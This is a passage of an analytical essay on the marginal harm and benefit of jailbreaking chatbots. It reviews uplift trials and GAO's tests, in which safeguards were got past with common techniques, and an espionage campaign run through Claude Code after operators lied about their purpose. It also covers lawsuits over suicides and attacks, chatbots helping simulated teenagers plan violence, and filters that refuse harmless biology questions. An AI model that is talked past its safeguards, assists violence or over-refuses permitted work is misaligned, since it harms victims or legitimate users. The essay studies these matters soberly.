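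That is still a large effect, and models helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, though, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices could spend up to an hour and a half. Models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49 percent, and novices using models scored 25 percent.

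Models failed to help on only one set, a long virology task, and that result is perhaps the most informative about marginal harm. All participants received a scientific paper that described the key method. Those without models scored 58 percent and those with models 53 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models would have helped most with the search that the paper made unnecessary. The evidence is shaky, because the models refused some requests and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the researchers' explanation is right, though, uplift depends heavily on what a person already has, and someone who has found the right document may gain little from a chatbot.

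### Why the two trials differ

The results are closer than they look. If novices without models get 5 percent right, the lower end of Zhang's interval means that novices with models succeed about 2.4 times as often, which is within the range that Hong and colleagues consider possible for a typical laboratory task. But the best estimates are far apart, at 1.42 times for Hong and roughly 3.5 for Zhang, and there are good reasons to expect a difference.

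A novice can answer a multiple-choice question by copying the model's choice without understanding it. In a laboratory, the same novice has to carry out the advice with steady hands and clean technique, and often needs to see how something is done. That is probably why YouTube was popular, and YouTube gave the internet group a strong alternative to AI. Mistakes also matter more in the laboratory than on a test, because a wrong choice of material can ruin days of work, and a novice may not know which of the model's instructions was wrong.

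The two main measures also treat partial success differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many questions, so a model that helped with only some of them still raised the average. Hong's main result counted only people who completed all three central tasks, so a model that helped someone complete just two did not change the figure.

Which trial is more relevant therefore depends on the kind of harm. A fraudster or a hacker works at a computer, like Zhang's participants. Someone who wants to make a weapon has to do physical work, as in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues made that work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the equipment and materials and simplifying some of the tasks. But both trials used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may well help novices more.

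### Access to a model is not a jailbreak

Neither trial tested jailbreaking. In Hong's, the models ran without their safety classifiers, so participants had the equivalent of a perfect jailbreak of those filters. It took no time, did not reduce the models' accuracy and could not get participants' accounts banned.

The models in Zhang's study had ordinary safeguards and refused some requests, but 89.6 percent of the participants who used them gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards fail. But many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory technique, so the safeguards may seldom have been triggered, and participants who were never refused didn't jailbreak anything.

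A trial to measure what a jailbreak adds would need three groups of novices: one with only the internet, one with a model whose safeguards work, and one with the same model jailbroken. If their success rates were 10, 25 and 30 percent, comparing the first group with the third would suggest that AI triples a novice's chances. But 15 of the 20 extra percentage points would come from help the model gives even with its safeguards working, and only five from the jailbreak. A trial without the second group can therefore greatly overstate what jailbreaking contributes, especially in a field like biology, where much dangerous knowledge is also textbook knowledge.

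*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) takes a step in this direction by testing what an additional safeguard on a biology assistant achieves beyond those the model's provider has already built in. In the two cases where the system seemed to block the right requests, the provider's own safeguards accounted for the effect, and the experiment produced no evidence of lower biological risk. A trial with all three groups would be harder to run because researchers would have to ask volunteers to jailbreak a model and then measure how well they do at something dangerous.

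### Public information, assembled in hours

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested jailbreaking, though not with novices, by covertly trying to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan serious attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, reports that all four eventually produced information that a malicious person could use. In every case the requests first triggered safeguards, such as refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts, but the staff got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

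None of the information was new, but each chatbot put it together in less than 12 hours. GAO says the same work would otherwise take weeks or months.

GAO tested the actual products with their safeguards on, which neither of the biology trials did. However, it had no comparison group making the same plan with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. GAO's staff are professional investigators, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests also stopped at a plan, so they don't show how many people could carry one out.

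A common argument against worrying about jailbreaks is that the information is already available elsewhere. Van hamme writes in *Jailbreaking* that a jailbroken chatbot currently provides little that people can't get from search engines, textbooks or online communities, though he thinks this will change as models become more capable and act more independently. GAO's tests support the claim that the information is available, but an attacker still has to find scattered facts, discard the wrong ones and fit the rest together, and a chatbot can do much of that work. A jailbreak might save two months for an attacker who would have succeeded anyway, but it makes the attack possible for someone who would otherwise have given up after a week.

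The value of the time a jailbreak saves depends on who uses it. A patient, well-organized group loses little by having to do its own research. Someone acting on a grudge may lose interest during weeks of reading, make a mistake, or talk to somebody who reports him. Even imperfect safeguards may stop people like this, and a quick jailbreak may help them the most.

### Someone able and willing

Even with a good plan, an attacker needs the skill to carry it out. In the laboratory trial, only nine of the 153 participants completed the central tasks, even though they had free materials, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and avoid attracting attention. For physical attacks of this kind, a lack of skill and equipment probably stops far more people than a chatbot's refusals do.

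Hacking is different, because the model can do more of the work itself. In *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) sees evidence that criminals already use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. He has seen little sign that they commonly use it to discover new software flaws, and he thinks this is because old flaws that nobody has fixed still bring in enough money. He believes attackers don't do extra work unless they have to, but would quickly adopt an AI that could run a whole attack for them.

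If Sanabria is right, a jailbreak can give a criminal a powerful ability without adding any harm, because the criminal's existing methods already work well enough. That could change quickly if software companies fixed the old flaws or if the models became easier to use. Sanabria's view also comes from experience of ordinary cybercrime, in which people want money and choose the easiest way to get it. It applies less well to someone who wants to hurt a particular person or cause as much damage as possible.

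People's willingness to commit a crime is hard to study in an experiment, since no volunteer will admit to planning one. The best evidence comes from documented cases, but these can't rule out a rare disaster that outweighs everything else.

### Would attackers switch to open-weight models?

Instead of jailbreaking a chatbot, attackers can use a search engine or run an open-weight model with its restrictions removed. The open-weight option makes the stronger case that they have alternatives. If that model is as good as Claude or ChatGPT, jailbreaking either of them adds nothing to what attackers could already do.

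By most estimates, the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models and has an interest in reporting a small gap, but one of its two sources is an independent estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

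In hacking, open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities and finds that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has stayed broadly the same since then. Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Anthropic's model dates from June, and Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November, so anyone could download a model with similar abilities about five months later.

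Open-weight models can already do serious damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that one of them, GLM 5.3, could produce working attacks on a popular web browser for roughly $1,000 each. AISI points out that a company can't recall such a model after releasing it.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, which limits how long a jailbreak can add anything. If a closed model can do something dangerous in June and an open-weight model can do it in November, jailbreaking the closed one matters for only those five months to anyone who could use the other. But closed models keep improving, so at any given time there are some things that only they can do, and a jailbreak's value depends on whether the attacker needs one of them. Mozilla says either kind of model will do for tasks of under eight hours. Writing a phishing email takes far less time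 than that, but breaking into a well-defended network may take much more.

It is less clear that attackers would switch. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware or a rented server, and setting one up takes some skill. Van hamme argues that attackers take the easiest route, which is to use open models, because removing a model's refusals once is easier than finding a new jailbreak whenever the company blocks the old one. That makes sense for a criminal group that will use the model every day. For someone who wants one answer tonight and already has ChatGPT on his phone, the easiest route is probably to try a jailbreak and give up if it fails.

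Substitution can therefore remove most, but not all, of the marginal harm. Suppose that 100 equally harmful fraudsters use jailbroken chatbots to write their messages, and that jailbreaking then becomes impossible. If 70 of them switch to an open-weight model and do just as well, 20 write their own messages and steal half as much, and 10 give up, victims lose 20 percent less money, so the marginal harm of jailbreaking is a fifth of the damage that jailbreakers do. The people who give up are likely to be the least skilled and least determined, so the fraction could be much smaller in areas where a single expert can do more damage than a thousand amateurs.

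Legitimate users can also turn to open-weight models instead of jailbreaking a chatbot. If these models are good enough for a fraudster, they are usually good enough for a novelist whose chatbot keeps refusing to help with a violent chapter. Their availability therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit that jailbreaking adds. It may reduce the harm more, because a criminal who expects to make money from a model has more reason to set one up than a writer who wants help with one scene.

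## Which real harms have been traced to jailbroken chatbots?

To blame a harm on jailbreaking, we need to know that someone suffered it, that a chatbot contributed, and that the user had to get around a restriction to get the chatbot's help. Most well-known cases meet the first two conditions, but far fewer clearly meet the third, often because few people have seen the full conversation.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

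The clearest case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025, in which a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

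This was a jailbreak in the strict sense, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work and the operators got around that training by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic's monitoring caught the activity because it went on for so long, but only after the campaign was under way.

Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes checking its work. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases and sorted the results by their value to a spy. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The jailbreak may not have caused these errors, since models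 also invent things for honest users.

The harm added by the jailbreak is harder to determine. The group had plenty of money and relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download, so it could probably have broken into some of the same networks without Claude, given more staff and time. The jailbreak may have added harm mainly by letting the group attack more targets at once.

Anthropic is also the only source for nearly all of this. It named none of the victims, so outsiders can't check what they lost. The company has some reason to play down the case, because it shows Claude's safeguards failing, but also to exaggerate it, because it makes Claude look powerful and Anthropic's investigators look good.

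### Crimes with no clear jailbreak

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected Russian state hackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. A single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 organizations, most of them connected to European politics, and published a search engine that let users search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

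Anthropic argues that attacks like these would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, AI greatly increased what the attackers could do, but the claim rests on the investigators' judgment and not on a comparison with attackers who had no AI.

Anthropic explains how the attackers used Claude in these three cases, and how they got access to it in two of them, but doesn't say whether Claude ever refused a request. The activist used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, for a month. The ShinyHunters affiliates switched to keys they had found on their victims' systems. Other people in the report hid their location because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their country. Using stolen keys and hiding one's location both break Anthropic's rules, but neither is jailbreaking, which works through what the user writes to the chatbot.

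Someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to write price requests and tender documents for goods that European export controls kept from Russia. This user may have jailbroken Claude, or Claude may have failed to recognize what it was helping with. Anthropic points out that each request looked mundane, and if Claude never refused, the user didn't need a jailbreak.

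When Claude did object, people usually found another way to do what they wanted. One Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude pointed out that a scheme for scoring staff was politically loaded, the same person relabelled it in neutral terms and kept using it. The relabelling was arguably a jailbreak, though a very easy one.

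A biology case in the report bears on whether people switch to other models. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. Its developer had built it to automatically use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of wanting to hurt anyone, and no injuries are known.

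Misuse can also do little damage. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly any real people seem to have responded to them. Ordinary fraud is less visible but more clearly harms people. An earlier report by Anthropic (2025) describes a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that create fake identities, all of which used AI.

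### Sexual images of real people

A sexual image of a real person, unlike advice about a weapon, can do damage as soon as somebody shares it, and making one with a chatbot takes no skill. One would therefore expect restrictions on such images to matter more than almost any others, and getting around them to be more harmful.

In the most prominent case, Virginia and Oregon have sued over Grok's creation of sexualized images of children, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Any real children in those images are the victims, and Grok generated the images in full. Whether jailbreaking was involved is much less clear. If users had to trick Grok into making the images, jailbreaking caused at least some of the harm, but if Grok made them for anyone who asked, the cause was a missing or broken restriction. The states'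 complaint is about what Grok produced, which is compatible with either explanation.

### Attackers with chat logs

Several people have used chatbots before attacking others. In 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reading logs from a ChatGPT account linked to the suspect. He says ChatGPT gave significant advice, and OpenAI says its chatbot is "not responsible".

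The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* mentions two more cases from that year. In Finland, a 16-year-old allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at a school. In Las Vegas, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives and tactics.

OpenAI staff flagged a ChatGPT user over possible violence, and the company closed the account but did not alert the police, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps*. Months later, the user allegedly carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, relays a *Mother Jones* investigation that found the shooter had been discussing mass violence with ChatGPT for months.

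The family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, accuses ChatGPT of encouraging his delusions. A chatbot can do harm by agreeing too readily with a paranoid man, even if he never tries to jailbreak it. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss the family's lawsuit merely because a related one is under way in a California state court.

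The main accusations in these cases are that a chatbot advised or encouraged the attacker, or that OpenAI should have warned someone. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that any of the attackers first had to get past a refusal. How much the chatbot contributed is also often uncertain. About half of American adults now use chatbots, so roughly half of American attackers would probably have chat logs even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Showing that a chatbot contributed therefore requires reading the logs closely to see whether the attacker learned something from it or became more determined because of it.

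Attackers can also avoid refusals by keeping quiet about their plans. In a test published in May 2026, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) asked ChatGPT questions that pointed strongly towards a school shooting without saying that he meant to kill anyone. ChatGPT gave him encouragement and tactical ideas before it stopped cooperating. The reporter was deliberately probing the safeguards, so this comes close to a jailbreak. But a real attacker might hide his intentions from everybody out of habit, and his conversation could look the same even if he never thought about safeguards.

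### The Raine case

The disagreement over what counts as a jailbreak is most serious in the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint*, which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes seven claims, including that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people about it. It also alleges that OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's guardrails before Adam's death, as eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reports.

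In a court filing that November, OpenAI argued that it wasn't responsible for the death, that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that he had circumvented its safety features. Adam's family also says in its lawsuit that he got around safety features to obtain information about methods (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*).

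His parents, however, argue in their complaint that his death was the "predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than a matter of a user "jailbreaking" the AI, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. They argue that OpenAI designed the model to foster psychological dependency while competing with other AI companies.

The public has seen only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats, which needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. That December, OpenAI said in an update that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision about the rest.

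No court appears to have decided which side is right, and there is no confirmed trial date. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that also represents the Raines, announced three more similar lawsuits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes families there finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

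OpenAI and the Raines could both be right about what happened. If Adam knew that ChatGPT was meant to withhold something and wrote whatever would make it answer, that was jailbreaking under the strict definition, even if he was in despair and the trick was very simple. But if a teenager can easily get past a safeguard meant to protect teenagers, that is still a reason to call the safeguard defective.

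It can also be unclear whether a user has got around a restriction or satisfied it. PBS reported that in an earlier study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online harms, researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers overcame ChatGPT's refusals with a trivial explanation. OpenAI presumably wants ChatGPT to accept a similar explanation from a nurse. When ChatGPT accepts a false one, people can call that a successful jailbreak or blame a lenient rule, and they can't tell which is right from the conversation alone.

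A study published on the day the Raines sued found that ChatGPT directly answered some high-risk questions about suicide, without the user having to explain why they were asking. Its lead author, Ryan McBain, told 404 Media that Adam's experiences were consistent with the problems his team had found. The finding weakens the argument that circumvention was the main cause, although it can't show which of the answers Adam received came after a refusal.

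An estimate of the harm done by jailbreaking should include only some of the harms alleged in the lawsuit. It would count the information that Adam got by circumventing safeguards, if he wouldn't have found it elsewhere, but not any dependency that came from ordinary conversation, since he didn't have to get past a refusal to develop it. People may blame OpenAI for both harms or for neither. How much responsibility a user bears for harming himself is partly a question about freedom, and the answer doesn't follow from whether he jailbroke the chatbot.

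### Ten chatbots and a supposed 13-year-old

In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the news channel CNN tested how chatbots that had not been jailbroken respond to someone planning violence. Their researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios, such as a school shooting, the assassination of a politician and the bombing of a synagogue. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they put clues about the user's motives into the prompts, including racist remarks and the vocabulary of incels, men who blame women for their lack of a sex life.

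The chatbots gave what the researchers called "actionable assistance" about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence 12 percent of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent. ChatGPT assisted in 61 percent, the Irish Examiner reports. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude was also the only chatbot that regularly tried to talk users out of violence, doing so in 76 percent of its responses. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, encouraged violence seven times.

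OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to refuse more requests about violence. Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model. In LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, Google also objects that the answers offered nothing one couldn't find in a library. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* takes the findings seriously but says they seem limited in scope and statistical rigor.

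The objections are partly valid. "Actionable assistance" covers very different things, including a campus map that ChatGPT provided, which a school may well have on its own website. The test had no comparison group using a search engine, so it can't show how much the chatbots added. The Center also chose the scenarios, and a campaigning organization has a reason to choose ones that chatbots handle badly. However, none of this explains why the chatbots differed so much. Claude and Perplexity faced the same kinds of supposed teenager, but only one usually objected.

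The researchers in this test needed no jailbreak, so stopping all jailbreaking would not have kept a real attacker from getting the same answers. People who cite such a study as evidence of harm from jailbreaking are counting harm caused by weak or missing safeguards.

A newer test by the Center measured harmful responses with and without a jailbreak. Its researchers again posed as children, this time asking ChatGPT about topics such as self-harm, eating disorders and poisons. They judged 41 percent of the responses harmful, rising to 82 percent when they used simple bypass techniques, Newsroom America reports. If those figures are right, about half of the harmful responses a jailbreaker received would have been available to a child who simply asked, and the bypass added the rest. This split is rough because the Center decided what counted as harmful and no real child was involved. But most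 studies of jailbreaking don't report how often a chatbot gives harmful responses without a bypass, which makes the bypass look responsible for all of them.

### How a case becomes public

The companies that hold the conversations choose which cases to describe, so the documented cases are not a random sample. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. It also sees only what happens on Claude. If a fraudster runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a log to publish, so closed chatbots probably account for a larger share of the known cases than of all AI-assisted crime.

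Outsiders can sometimes confirm a company's account. Microsoft published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian hackers used to infect guests' devices, and an investigative group tipped Anthropic off about the propagandist in the Central African Republic. This corroboration makes it more likely that the attacks happened, but it is much weaker evidence of Claude's part in them, which only Anthropic could observe.

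Victims rarely know that a chatbot was involved. A hotel guest whose phone was infected can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the malware, and someone who falls for a phishing email can't tell whether its author jailbroke a chatbot, used an open-weight model or wrote it without AI. Chatbot companies miss cases too. At OpenAI, a tiny group searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

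Prevented harm is even harder to see. If ChatGPT refuses to help an angry man hurt someone and he gives up, there is no victim, police report or lawsuit. The same is true when a jailbreak fails. The known cases therefore mostly involve safeguards that failed, and can't be used to estimate how often safeguards work.

A chatbot's role in a death or shooting, on the other hand, is likely to be discovered, because detectives search the attacker's devices, parents read their child's chats, and lawyers and reporters investigate. Few people investigate a stolen $300 that thoroughly. Suppose that chatbots contribute to ten shootings and 100,000 frauds in a year, and that investigators discover the chatbot's role in eight of the shootings but only one in 10,000 of the frauds. The public would then know of eight shootings and ten frauds, and might conclude that chatbots contribute to about as many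 shootings as frauds.

The known total leaves out hidden frauds, but it includes harm that attackers would have done without a chatbot and cases where someone calls an ordinary answer a jailbreak. We therefore can't assume that the true total is larger.

The 2025 spying campaign is probably enough to show that jailbreaking has hurt people. Calculating how often it does would require counts of both jailbreaks and the harms they caused, and nobody has published either. The known cases are compatible with one serious harm per million jailbreaks, and with a rate a hundred times higher or lower.

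## What do users gain by getting past a refusal, and could they gain it another way?

Getting past a refusal is easiest to defend when the request was harmless. Some of these refusals are mistakes, but companies also block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all questions about biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, knowing that this would stop many legitimate users. A student who tricked Fable 5 into explaining natural selection would still have been jailbreaking it, but would have hurt nobody.

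### Why filters block so many innocent requests

A filter can use only the text of a request, and people with opposite purposes can write the same text. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might ask for help with that step in the same words. Someone asking about pain during sex also uses many of the same words as someone asking for pornography.

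A typical filter scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. Because some harmless requests score as high as harmful ones, a stricter threshold blocks more of both. Anthropic also deliberately adds a safety margin, so its filter blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a chatbot a million biology questions a week, and that 100 of them are harmful. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the harmful questions and 1 percent of the others will block 90 harmful questions and 9,999 innocent ones, so more than 99 percent of the questions it blocks are innocent. If the company makes the filter stricter, so that it blocks 99 percent of the harmful questions and 5 percent of the others, it will block nine more harmful questions and about 40,000 more innocent ones.

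Whether that is a good trade depends on what the nine questions would have led to. It is a terrible trade if they were requests for insulting limericks, but a company could reasonably accept it if one of them might have helped someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic gives this reason for its broad filter. When harmful requests are rare, we should expect a high share of the people blocked to be innocent, even if the filter is well made.

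### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Some companies do much better than others at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 research tasks, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a given target, and made three versions of each. In the harmless version, the target was an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version, it came from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis. In the most sensitive version, it was a toxin or came from one of the germs that the US government controls most tightly. In May 2026, they put all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had other AI models judge which answers were refusals. Six of the models show how widely the results varied:

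| Model | Refusals, harmless version | Refusals, most sensitive version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Differences in strictness alone don't explain these results, because a model that refused sensitive prompts more often would then also refuse harmless ones more often. Grok refused few harmless prompts, yet it refused all 15 plainly harmful requests in a separate set every time. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6, which had already refused all of the most sensitive prompts. The test therefore detected no benefit from the extra refusals, though they might have made the model harder to jailbreak. Even the most sensitive prompts described legitimate research, so a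 perfect model might not refuse them all.

These rates apply to protein design, not to biology in general, and they vary by task. The four Claude models together refused about 10 percent of the harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure, but 84 percent of those about designing enzymes.

Fable 5 initially refused much simpler questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026, used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam collection. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology and 8 of 15 in college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about giraffes and natural selection. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is too few for precise rates, but a filter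 that blocks all 15 high-school biology questions is not separating dangerous questions from harmless ones.

A separate evaluation supports the same conclusion. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent when the evaluators counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model must have refused more than a third of the questions.

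Anthropic's own figure sounds far lower. At the launch it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, as Claburn reports in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026). Both could be right, because an average over all users is a poor measure of how often a medical student gets refused. If 4 percent of sessions involved biology (an invented figure), the filter could have stopped every one of them and still stayed below 5 percent.

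Anthropic has since loosened these filters. In August 2026, it rewrote the biology filter's rules and retrained the filter, which then blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic expected the change to help most with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. The next version, Fable 5.1, also interrupts programmers over cybersecurity about 60 percent less often, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. People can now use it to find flaws in software, but it still won't write attacks that exploit them or help with penetration testing, in which a security expert attacks a client's systems with permission to test their defenses.

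One of Fable 5's restrictions, which limited its help with developing advanced AI models, was hidden from users until Anthropic apologized and made it visible (Fortune, 2026). Hidden limits are worse for legitimate users than open refusals, because someone who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor has no reason to look for a better one elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have published comparable rates for fiction or sexual health. The evidence there is mostly individual complaints, such as that of the Briton whose chatbot refused to help with a gory scene in a book.

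### Claude and the hantavirus outbreak

Even public health researchers can run into over-refusal. Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. This was probably the May 2026 outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which Stobbe (2026) covers in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*.

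Little else about the case is public, including what the researchers asked, how long the problem lasted, and whether it delayed their work. It's also unclear how they were using Claude, because the CDC's parent department had already cut off its employees' access after President Trump declared Anthropic a supply chain risk (NOTUS, *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*). Similarly, Claude answered another user's questions about hantavirus but flagged the chat as soon as the user asked about developing a vaccine (online discussion, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*).

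Nobody has suggested that the CDC researchers jailbroke Claude, so their case shows a drawback of safeguards rather than a benefit of jailbreaking. Jailbreaking would benefit someone in their position if it gave her help that she could not have got from colleagues, databases or another chatbot. OpenAI seems to have worried about such users more than Anthropic did. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers.

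### Fun, stories and pretend romance

The British survey found that many people who try to get past refusals are exploring or having fun. Twenty enjoyable minutes spent trying to outwit a chatbot are a small but real benefit, even if nothing useful comes of them. An evaluation that counted only useful answers would leave out this enjoyment, and by the same standard would give no value to most chess games, novels and football matches.

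A better objection is that some of this fun hurts other people. For example, a user might enjoy making a chatbot write abuse about a classmate. One could weigh that pleasure against the harm to the classmate, which will usually be larger, or hold that pleasure in hurting people should count for nothing. The choice matters little for the puzzle solvers, since they have no victim.

Other users want the content itself. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,468 descriptions of chatbots that people had created on Character.AI and 2,078 Reddit posts by users of the service. The two most prominent uses were romantic role-play, often with a powerful and somewhat menacing man, and making up stories with the chatbot. Some users complained that the chatbots pushed the sex and violence too far, and many complained that there wasn't enough of either. Loosening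 the filter for everyone would therefore please many users and make things worse for others.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied 22,374 online discussions about the same service. They describe it as a "socio-emotional sandbox", where people try out social roles and express feelings without involving another person. For example, a shy user might rehearse a confession of love. But Ma and colleagues also found that users became emotionally attached to the chatbots or felt embarrassed, and Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 posts related to addiction. Conversations that a user enjoys may not be good for them in the long run, and neither study can establish how often this happens. Both studies also cover companion chatbot use in general, so they show what people want from these conversations but not what they gain by breaking a rule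 to get it.

Some users enjoy jailbreaking as a puzzle, and unlike most other gains, this one depends on the restrictions. A chatbot that answered everything would write the novelist's scene but leave the puzzle solver nothing to solve. Puzzle solvers could instead enter authorized hacking contests or join Anthropic's bounty program, though few people would apply to a bounty program for twenty minutes of fun.

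### The next-best way to get an answer

The benefit of jailbreaking is only what it adds to the best alternative:

benefit of the jailbreak = value of the jailbroken answer − value of the best alternative − cost of jailbreaking

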